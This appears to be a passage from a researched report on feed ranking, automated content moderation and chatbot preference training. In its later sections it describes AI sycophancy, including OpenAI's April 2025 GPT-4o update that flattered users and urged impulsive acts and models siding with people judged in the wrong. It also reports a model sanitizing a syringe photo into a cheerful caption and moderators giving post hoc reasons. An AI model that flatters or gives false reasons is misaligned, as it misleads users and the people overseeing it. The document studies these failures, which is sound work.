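That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Under the new points system, a substantial comment was worth thirty likes, whether it was favourable or hostile.

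Facebook's own data scientists reached similar conclusions, writing that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Researchers at the company also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the new algorithm had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80%. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

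The staff also proposed remedies. One part of the formula raised a post's rank if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her notes, he was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook announced a limited change of this kind for political content in August 2021.

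Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

The documents are strong evidence of what managers knew and when, but weaker evidence about politics. The Polish figure is one party's estimate of its own behaviour, and that party had a reason to blame Facebook for its tone. Peretti had an interest too, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018. The memos also cannot show what Polish voters would have read or thought if Facebook had not changed the weights.

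### What happened when researchers changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, then called Facebook, gave a sample of consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). The experiment covered more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. It was one of a group of studies that used data from September to December 2020, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*.

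People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not detectably change.

Many people took this as a defence of the algorithm. The researcher Solomon Messing argued in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the Meta studies did not support the idea of a meaningful "filter bubble" in 2020. He noted that Facebook's ranking had shown people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

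In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether engagement ranking gives people what they would choose for themselves. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets in random order.

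The tweets the algorithm picked expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread, and by convention a difference of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.) Among political tweets, the gap rose to 0.75. The algorithm's picks also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24, and made readers feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17.

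Participants rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's tests had shown that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer. Together, these results are good evidence of a gap between what holds people's attention and what they say they value, at least in politics. However, the ratings come from a single point in time and from a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues also caution that feelings reported straight after reading a tweet may not last.

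In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025), a third team altered the content of the feed directly. They had 1,256 X users install a browser extension before the 2024 presidential election. As each user's feed loaded, an LLM checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. It flagged posts that expressed at least four, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

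For the last seven days of a ten-day study, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, the group that saw fewer flagged posts warmed to the opposing party by 2.11 degrees on a 0-to-100 scale, and the group that saw more cooled by 2.48 degrees. Both estimates are imprecise, and the smallest plausible effects are close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-run growth in partisan hostility in the United States. They surveyed people the day after the study ended, so they don't know how long the effect lasted.

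The posts also affected how angry people felt while scrolling. Those who saw fewer of them reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about five points more. Neither difference was detectable by the end of the study.

Engagement ranking selects hostile posts, and hostile posts make people dislike their opponents. However, the newest large experiment tested both steps together and did not find that engagement ranking polarises people, although it did find something else.

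In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Because roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

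Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative on several current issues. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who weren't. The share with a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33% to 41%. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, how they felt about the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

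The accounts that people followed help to explain why the switch worked in only one direction. The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People new to it began to follow conservative activists and kept following them, and turning off the ranking does not undo those choices. In a chronological feed, they would then have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched.

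The result makes the earlier study of Facebook and Instagram less reassuring. Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm for people who had already used it, perhaps for years, and whose lists of friends and pages it may have helped to build. They found that removing it had little effect, but it could still have had a large effect when people first started using it.

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the survey didn't measure. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform during one summer. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter the previous autumn may not explain the tilt, since an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

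### How much harm this amounts to

Researchers have established only modest harm to individuals. Engagement ranking shows people angrier political posts than they say they want, and hostile posts temporarily worsen their mood. The evidence for lasting damage to well-being is much weaker. A separate dispute over whether addictive design has injured young users has reached the courts.

Experiments like these would also miss rare but serious harm. If a feed seriously harmed one user in ten thousand, a study of five thousand people would probably include no such case, and one case would barely change the average. A finding of no average effect is therefore good evidence about typical users but weak evidence about the most vulnerable ones.

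The experiment on X is solid evidence that a feed can change political opinions. Whether a conservative shift is a harm depends partly on the reader's own politics. But people of any politics can object that users' views shifted because of a default setting they had no way to inspect.

Whether feeds have polarised whole societies remains disputed. Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found that replacing a platform's ranking with a chronological feed made people less hostile to the other party. But both experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. If a Polish party writes nastier posts because nasty posts rank well, people with chronological feeds read those posts too. Both groups then suffer the same harm, so comparing them cannot reveal it. The memos from Facebook's staff describe this kind of harm, and the experiments neither refute nor confirm them.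 Stone was also right that partisan hostility was rising long before platforms began ranking feeds.

### Machine learning and the choice of weights

None of this required a generative model. Facebook adopted its new weights nearly five years before ChatGPT appeared, and Twitter's algorithm in early 2023 selected from posts that people had written. The continuity claim therefore holds for political anger and unwanted influence on opinion.

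Machine learning was still a necessary part of the harm, even though it wrote none of the posts. A newspaper editor who wants to sell copies can lead with stories that provoke outrage, but every reader gets the same front page. To order posts separately for each of nearly three billion users, Facebook needed a model that could predict what each of them would do.

The weights support the institutional claim. Changing them is easier than inventing a new technology, and Facebook's experience in 2020 comes close to a controlled comparison. With much the same software and users, a different weighting reduced the spread of false civic and health information. Zuckerberg had the power to apply that weighting more widely and had heard the case for it. Under Davies's law, that makes him accountable for the decision. But no publisher, party or user could require him to explain the decision, and outsiders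 learned of it only because the documents became public.

Facebook also had a financial reason for its decision. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms tune their feeds to increase measures such as session length and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. In 2020, advertising brought in nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue.

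The sacrifice might have been smaller than Zuckerberg feared. When Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile posts down the feed, they saw no significant change in the time people spent on X or in how often people liked and reposted. But a sample of that size could easily miss a one per cent loss, which would matter a great deal to a company that earns its money from attention.

A more accountable company would still have to decide what to optimise instead of engagement. The obvious candidate is what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering each participant's twenty or so tweets according to their stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers felt no warmer towards their opponents than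 after the engagement feed. With a larger pool of tweets, the method might have found polite ones from opponents that people were happy to read. Even so, the simulation suggests that a company could faithfully follow its users' stated preferences and still give them a one-sided feed.

This is a problem for anyone who blames only institutions. Better oversight could force a company to find and correct omissions in its target sooner, but it could not supply a perfect target for either a feed or a chatbot trained on users' approval.

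### Generative models inside the recommender

Ranking systems and generative AI have since become harder to distinguish. X's engineers adapted their current ranking model from Grok-1, an LLM, although they use it to predict reactions rather than to write text. Other companies use generative models to interpret searches, label images and write captions, and feed the results into their ranking systems.

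In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2025), Herlihy, Xi and colleagues at the image-sharing company Pinterest try to list the harms that generative models could cause when used behind a feed or a search box, leaving out chatbots. Many of these harms are familiar from earlier recommenders, which reproduced stereotypes and served minority groups badly, often because the training data under-represented those groups or a classifier missed an offensive post.

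Generative models can produce the same harms for different reasons. Developers train them to be helpful, which may lead them to guess confidently when they lack information. When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suggest fashion products for a 25-year-old stock trader, it recommended men's clothes. When it gave travel advice to users called Ali and Michael, it told both to inform their bank before leaving, but it warned only Ali that the bank might otherwise freeze his accounts.

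A rule meant to prevent offence can also cause problems. The team asked the model to expand the search "outfits for women 50+" without mentioning the user's sensitive characteristics. It suggested phrases such as "comfortable yet stylish footwear options", which left out the age and sex the user had deliberately typed. An older search engine might also have served the user badly, but not because of an instruction to avoid sensitive characteristics.

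The paper's clearest candidate for a new harm is "sanitization", in which a model describes something dangerous in cheerful terms. The team showed GPT-4o a photograph of used syringes among litter and asked for a caption with a positive, uplifting tone where possible. The model wrote an invitation to join a movement for a cleaner planet and left out the syringes. Without the instruction about tone, it described the syringes accurately.

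Whether this is new depends on how one describes it. A user who comes across a dangerous image suffers an old harm, and a human cataloguer told to be upbeat might have written the same caption. The difference is that an instruction added to make the product kinder can hide the danger from the company's own checks, across as many images as the company processes. That fits the claim that AI amplifies old harms at least as well as the claim that it creates new ones. A company also chose the instruction, just as Facebook chose its weights, though here the harm would surprise the people who wrote it.

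Nobody yet knows how common the problem is. Herlihy and colleagues offer single outputs as illustrations and do not measure how often such failures occur on Pinterest or elsewhere. Their explanation of why sanitization could go unnoticed is still convincing. Automated checks often examine the text a model has written without re-examining the image it describes, and nothing in the caption about a cleaner planet would lead a text-only check to block the photograph of the syringes.

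## How automated moderation decides, and why its decisions are hard to contest

The check that might miss those syringes is one part of a platform's moderation system. Ranking affects how many people see a post, while moderation determines whether anyone can see it and whether its author keeps the account. Platforms had automated much of moderation before they had LLMs.

### One post, from upload to appeal

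If a man in Aleppo uploads a video of a street after an air strike, the platform first computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the hashes of material it has already banned, such as child abuse images and terrorist propaganda. A match doesn't show why someone posted the footage, so a news report that includes part of a banned propaganda film may also match.

If nothing matches, a classifier examines the video. Engineers trained it on examples that people labelled as allowed or forbidden, and it produces a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the new video is to be forbidden. The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. A company might remove everything above 0.95 automatically, send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer and leave the rest alone. The company can also demote a post, which stays online but reaches few people, and the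 author may see no sign of this.

If a platform removes a video, the uploader may get a notice that names a rule and offers an appeal. A person or another automated system may review the appeal. Americans have little recourse beyond that, because federal law shields platforms from most lawsuits over moderation.

Companies often describe a threshold as a level of confidence, which makes it sound like a property of the software. Suppose the score is an accurate probability p that a post breaks the rules. Let h be the harm done by leaving up a post that breaks them, and c the harm done by removing one that doesn't. On average, leaving the post up does p·h of harm and removing it does (1 − p)·c, so removal is the better choice when

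p > c / (c + h)

The removal threshold should be 0.1 if missing a propaganda video is nine times as bad as losing a record of an air strike, and 0.9 if losing the record is nine times as bad. An engineer can use test data to measure how often the classifier is wrong, but not to decide how the harm of spreading propaganda compares with the loss of evidence for a future war crimes trial. Somebody at the company makes that judgement, even if only by accepting a default setting.

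### Why rare violations cause so many false alarms

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts and 1,000 of them break the rules. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 posts correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so only 8.3% of its 10,890 flags are correct. The mistakes outnumber the correct flags because 999 posts follow the rules for every one that breaks them.

Raising the threshold removes most of these false alarms but lets more violations through. In the table, the higher threshold catches half of the violations and wrongly flags one innocent post in 10,000.

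| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 900 | 500 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 500 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 9,990 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 8.3% | 83% |
| Share of violations caught (recall) | 90% | 50% |

A company can partly avoid this trade-off by paying people to check the flagged posts. At one minute per post, one reviewer would need about 23 eight-hour days to check 10,890 posts.

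The accuracy figures that companies like to publish conceal all of this. The classifier with the lower threshold classifies about 99% of the million posts correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would get about 99.9% right. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight large platforms gave for their own automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. If those numbers are right, its systems rarely flagged an innocent post but missed nearly half of the violations. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements, a gap so wide that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

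### Errors before language models

In 2017 YouTube introduced machine learning to find extremist content, and its systems removed thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria. Human rights groups had been collecting such footage as evidence. YouTube restored many of the videos after complaints, but uploaders who had died or lost access to their accounts could not contest the removals.

Demotion is harder to notice, and most people whose accounts are demoted without explanation never find out, so they can't challenge it in court. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, did find out, and in 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken EU law by restricting his account's visibility without properly telling him why.

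The best measurement of errors comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026). Native speakers of eight languages used Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct to label 540,000 tweets, drawn from every public tweet posted on one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had been no more likely to remove those that called for violence. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than similar neutral tweets, but for hateful tweets the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

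The classifiers were part of the problem. Tonneau and colleagues found that none of them, at any threshold, caught most hateful tweets without also flagging many innocent ones. Most of the false alarms came from swearing that targeted no protected group. But the classifiers ranked tweets well, with roughly half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% by score. At a prevalence of 0.29%, about one in 22 of those top-scoring tweets would be hateful, which is too few for automatic removal but enough to make human review worthwhile.

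The researchers then simulated reviewers working down the list, with widely seen tweets nearer the top. Twitter's reported staff could have prevented about a quarter of people's exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of that exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. They concluded that hate speech persisted because of how Twitter spent its money, not because of technical limits. These estimates depend on reviewers acting soon after a tweet appears, and they cover only text.

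Their data also allow one of the comparisons that could separate the effects of technology from those of accountability. German law at the time required platforms to remove illegal hate speech and threatened fines of up to €50 million, but Twitter removed no more of it in German than in other languages. This is only weak evidence against the institutional claim, because German authorities had used the fines against failures of reporting and procedure, so the law did little to hold companies accountable for what they left online.

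### What disclosure rules have revealed

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has covered most platforms since February 2024, requires a platform that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, to send the user a statement of reasons that is "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". The platform must also put a copy of the statement, without the post itself, in a public database. The user can complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The user can then take the dispute to an independent body.

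The eight platforms sent the database 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. These statements record private decisions, but they contain few specifics that anyone could contest. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that over 99.8% of statements refer to the platform's own terms rather than to any law. The form offers seventeen categories of violation, including a catch-all for other breaches of the terms. Nudity appears under the catch-all, and every specific offence is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can nearly always choose the catch-all truthfully.

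*Record Sufficiency* (2026) found nothing in the format of such a statement that would let an outsider work out how the platform had reached its decision. The paper doesn't regard this as a fault in the database, which has to leave out personal data. The notice sent to the user may contain more, and its quality matters more to them.

The platforms' periodic reports also contradict their statements in the database. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their individual statements as fully automated, so an outsider could get opposite answers from the same company about how often software alone decides. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against content for breaking its terms, but the database holds about 170,000 matching statements. X reported almost 21 million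 such actions, but the database holds no matching statements.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, or about 50 million. The blogger Kieran Maynard, who added up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, puts the share at about 40%. Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal when they think they have a case. Maynard also counted 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", 1.5 million of them at YouTube, so complaining carries a risk.

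The newest figures from outside the companies are in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made about 10,300 decisions and found for the user in 88% of them, largely because in 72% of all decisions the platform had not supplied the disputed material and the user won by default. In the 2,907 cases it could examine, the centre disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave one up.

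People who lose a whole account fare worst. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied enough information for it to decide fewer than 150 on their merits. It sided with the user in 35% of those. Its decisions also aren't binding. Three civil society groups brought it over 1,000 cases about hateful posts that platforms had left up, and it knew of only a handful in which the platform had acted on the centre's ruling.

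The opacity of the classifier doesn't explain these failures. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the post that led to a ban, although sending it to a reviewer is clerical work. A user can therefore win before an independent body and still not get the account back, which makes the procedure an accountability sink even though it includes an appeal.

### What language models change

An ordinary classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled examples, and engineers need new labels when the rule changes. An LLM can judge a post directly against the written rule, so a company can change its policy by editing a paragraph. The company can also ask the model to give a reason for its decision. Many websites used Perspective API, a Google classifier, to score comments. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a study of how models treat slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, describes Perspective's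 retirement as part of a wider move to LLM-based moderation.

Meta has publicly gone furthest in shifting moderation to AI. In March 2026 it announced that it would use more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these tools are built on LLMs. According to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, LLMs had replaced half of all requests for human review by the summer, and Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, though the company says its motive is quality.

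Meta's tests support it up to a point. The company says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, find 10% more violations, and work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier tools covered about 80 languages. But the percentage improvements mean little without the starting rates, and an average can hide a decline in smaller languages. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees described that kind of decline to the *Guardian*. They said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, that some teams have lost up to half their staff, and that users find it harder than before to get a mistake corrected. Neither Meta nor staff whose colleagues have lost their jobs are neutral, but Meta has the data that would settle the matter.

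Independent tests have produced worse results than Meta's, though they used models that developers have since replaced. When Tonneau and colleagues gave their tweets to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without any examples to learn from, it caught most of the hate but also flagged a great many tweets that weren't hateful. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found LLM moderators weak at recognising subtle hate speech and implicit racial and gender bias. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2025), Malik, Sharma and colleagues added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to posts and found some verdicts flipped. Larger models flipped less often, which suggests this problem may shrink.

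In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, most of which combined one of 125 groups with a hateful phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with a moderation tool from Mistral. For identical attacks on "woke people", scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, some systems also flagged a slur in a friendly sentence, while others judged the sentence as a whole.

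The companies define their scores differently, so a gap in scores exaggerates the gap in decisions if each customer sets its own threshold. But a platform that changes supplier and keeps its threshold still changes its rules in practice, even though its written rules stay the same. Perspective, an older system, also disagreed with the LLMs, so this kind of inconsistency did not begin with generative models.

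The greater change is in who checks the first system's work. Appeals correct fewer mistakes when the second reviewer tends to make the same ones as the original reviewer. In the earlier example, people reviewed the 9,990 false alarms before any posts were removed. If they mistakenly confirm 5% of those, about 500 innocent posts come down. If every author then appeals to a second person, who errs at the same rate but independently of the first, about 25 posts stay down. But if one LLM does both reviews, with the same instructions and no new information, it will probably repeat its mistakes, and nearly all 500 will stay down.

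Meta has said that people will continue to play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who had lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Both can be true if people handle some of the appeals, or if they approve what a system recommends.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

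LLMs could fix the worst feature of the European statements, which is their lack of specific explanations. A platform can't pay people to write 630 million specific explanations in six months, but it could use a model to generate them, including which sentence of a post broke which rule and why the exception for satire did not apply. Users could then respond to the specific reasons for a decision.

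But a model can give a fluent reason that played no part in its decision. *xList-Hate* (2026) observes that most explanations in automated hate speech detection are still post hoc, meaning the system produces them after reaching its verdict. Suppose a model removes a joke written in a dialect and cites an insult in the second line as the reason. If it allows the same joke, insult included, in standard English, then the dialect made the difference and the explanation was false. The user cannot discover this because they see only one verdict on one version. Malik and colleagues could find such changes in verdict because they ran many versions of the same post.

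Human moderators and judges also give reasons after the fact, and nobody can inspect their motives. Courts can still review a judge's decision because an appeal tests whether the stated reason is true of the case and supported by the law, regardless of the judge's motives. An LLM's stated reason could be tested in the same way, provided that whoever hears the appeal can see the post and overrule the model. But it would not reveal a bias that runs across thousands of decisions, each with a plausible reason. Finding such a bias requires tests on altered posts, which only the platform or someone with access to its system can run. A convincing false reason could also persuade a user to drop a good appeal.

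### The classifier or the appeal?

An appeal process can correct only the mistakes that people contest. If a share a of wrongly penalised users appeal and a share s of them succeed, the fraction of mistakes that remains is 1 − a·s. Suppose 5% of the 9,990 authors appeal and four in five of them win. The platform restores about 400 posts, and about 9,590 stay down. Halving the false-alarm rate would have prevented 4,995 of these removals without anyone having to appeal. The classifier and its threshold therefore affect the number of wrongful removals far more than appeals do. The same holds for demotion, which few users know they could contest.

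How much harm a mistake does depends more on the appeal than on the software. An author whose post is restored within an hour loses little, while a business that permanently loses its account may lose most of its customers. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and for suspended accounts the decision was usually a default ruling that the platform did not have to carry out. Better software would suspend fewer accounts by mistake, but it would not help the people whose accounts were still wrongly suspended.

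Companies also control much of the first stage, because they set the threshold and decide how many people check the flags. The Twitter study indicates that more reviewers could have removed much of the hate that its software was already ranking near the top. The technology does impose a limit, since no setting in that study caught most of the hate without many false alarms. LLMs may loosen that limit. Meta's 13% would benefit users if the company kept enough people to hear the appeals, but it is using the same technology to cut the number of human reviewers.

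## How chatbots are trained to please, and what follows

Chatbot developers train their models to please users, whereas a moderation system has to apply a platform's rules whether or not users like the result. Training a chatbot to please users can make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

### From ratings to rewards

A model trained only to predict text doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers next show it examples of good answers. Preference training follows. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives every answer a number r, called its reward. Under the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

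P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 0.405, A wins 60% of the time. Engineers then adjust the chatbot to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the chatbot's answer, and E is an average over many answers. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's answers have shifted from those it gave before this stage, and β sets how heavily that shift is penalised. Without the penalty, training could push the chatbot towards strange text that gets a high score from the reward model. The formula has no term for truth, so training rewards accuracy only as far as the raters do.

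### How a mild preference for flattery grows

Suppose a woman who wants to open a café asks a chatbot whether her budget works, but she has forgotten to include tax. A correct answer points this out, while a flattering one praises the plan and calls the budget sound. Before preference training, the chatbot gives the flattering answer 20% of the time. Some raters notice the missing tax, but more like the encouragement, so the flattering answer wins 60% of comparisons.

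*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the exact solution to the training formula. In this example, the odds of a flattering answer start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^(0.405/β), which equals 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Training multiplies the odds by | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |

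When β is small and 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, training produces a chatbot that flatters nearly every time. If 60% had preferred the correct answer instead, training with β at 0.1 would have cut the share of flattering answers to less than 1%.

Shapira and his co-authors tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a chatbot write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

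Preference training therefore pushed towards the truth on most questions in this test. Companies' private reward models may do better or worse. Raters may reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens when a user clicks a thumbs-up button.

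### Comparing the reward with a feed's score

Preference training has a counterpart for nearly every part of a feed's weighted score.

| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the system scores | Posts that people have written | Answers that the model could write |
| What the score predicts | Likes, replies, reposts, reports | Which answer people will prefer |
| What the company sets | The weight on each reaction | The weight on each source of reward, and β |
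| What a high score does | Moves a post up the page | Makes an answer more likely |
| What limits the effect | The posts available | The KL penalty |

Some developers have trained chatbots specifically for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system on the Chai Research chatbot platform that generated several replies, scored them with a reward model built from users' behaviour, and rejected those with low scores. The system ranked replies much as a social media feed ranks posts, except that a machine wrote the candidates. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, it lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%.

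*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how likely a user is to give an answer a "Love" reaction. Its developers chose that reaction partly because it was associated with long-term use of the product. Across ten past updates, the model's predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the rate of real users' Love reactions. The developers warned that the score mainly captures positive tone and that a company should use it only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

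Earlier systems were also optimized for approval and return visits, so the continuity claim is correct about the objective. The largest difference in the table is what the system scores. A feed can show the café owner a flattering post about her budget only if somebody has written one, and nobody has, whereas a chatbot can write that praise on request.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company later admitted that, besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail in a second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

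OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

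An example with invented numbers shows how a change of weights could do this. Suppose the correct answer about the café scores 0.5 higher than the flattering one on the main signal, but 0.8 lower on users' clicks. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and the clicks 0.3, the correct answer scores 0.11 higher overall. If both have a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.15 higher. With β at 0.1 and the same starting point as before, the share of flattering answers after training is about 8% with the first weights and 53% with the second, although the users' and raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

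OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, even though the company's guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it because of these positive signals, which it later said was "the wrong call".

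By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the metrics look good.

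This is the best documented case of a training method and a company's decision combining to cause a problem. Without the new signal and the other changes, OpenAI would probably have shipped a less flattering model, even with the same release procedure. The flattering model would also have stayed inside the company if a rule had let uneasy testers stop a release. Both the training changes and the release decision were needed to cause the problem, so the episode doesn't favour either side of the argument about causes.

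The evidence comes only from OpenAI, which describes its explanation as an early assessment and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The company hasn't published the model's weights or a test that removes one change at a time. But it had little reason to make up an account in which it overruled its own experts.

Facebook's staff warned about its ranking formula for years, while OpenAI reversed its update within days. This may be partly because anyone can recognise flattery in their own conversation, whereas no Facebook user could see the weights in its formula. OpenAI explained its decision and changed it, which meets two of the conditions for accountability, but no outside body could have required it to do either.

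### What flattery does to people's judgement

The April version was extreme, but ordinary chatbots flatter people too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

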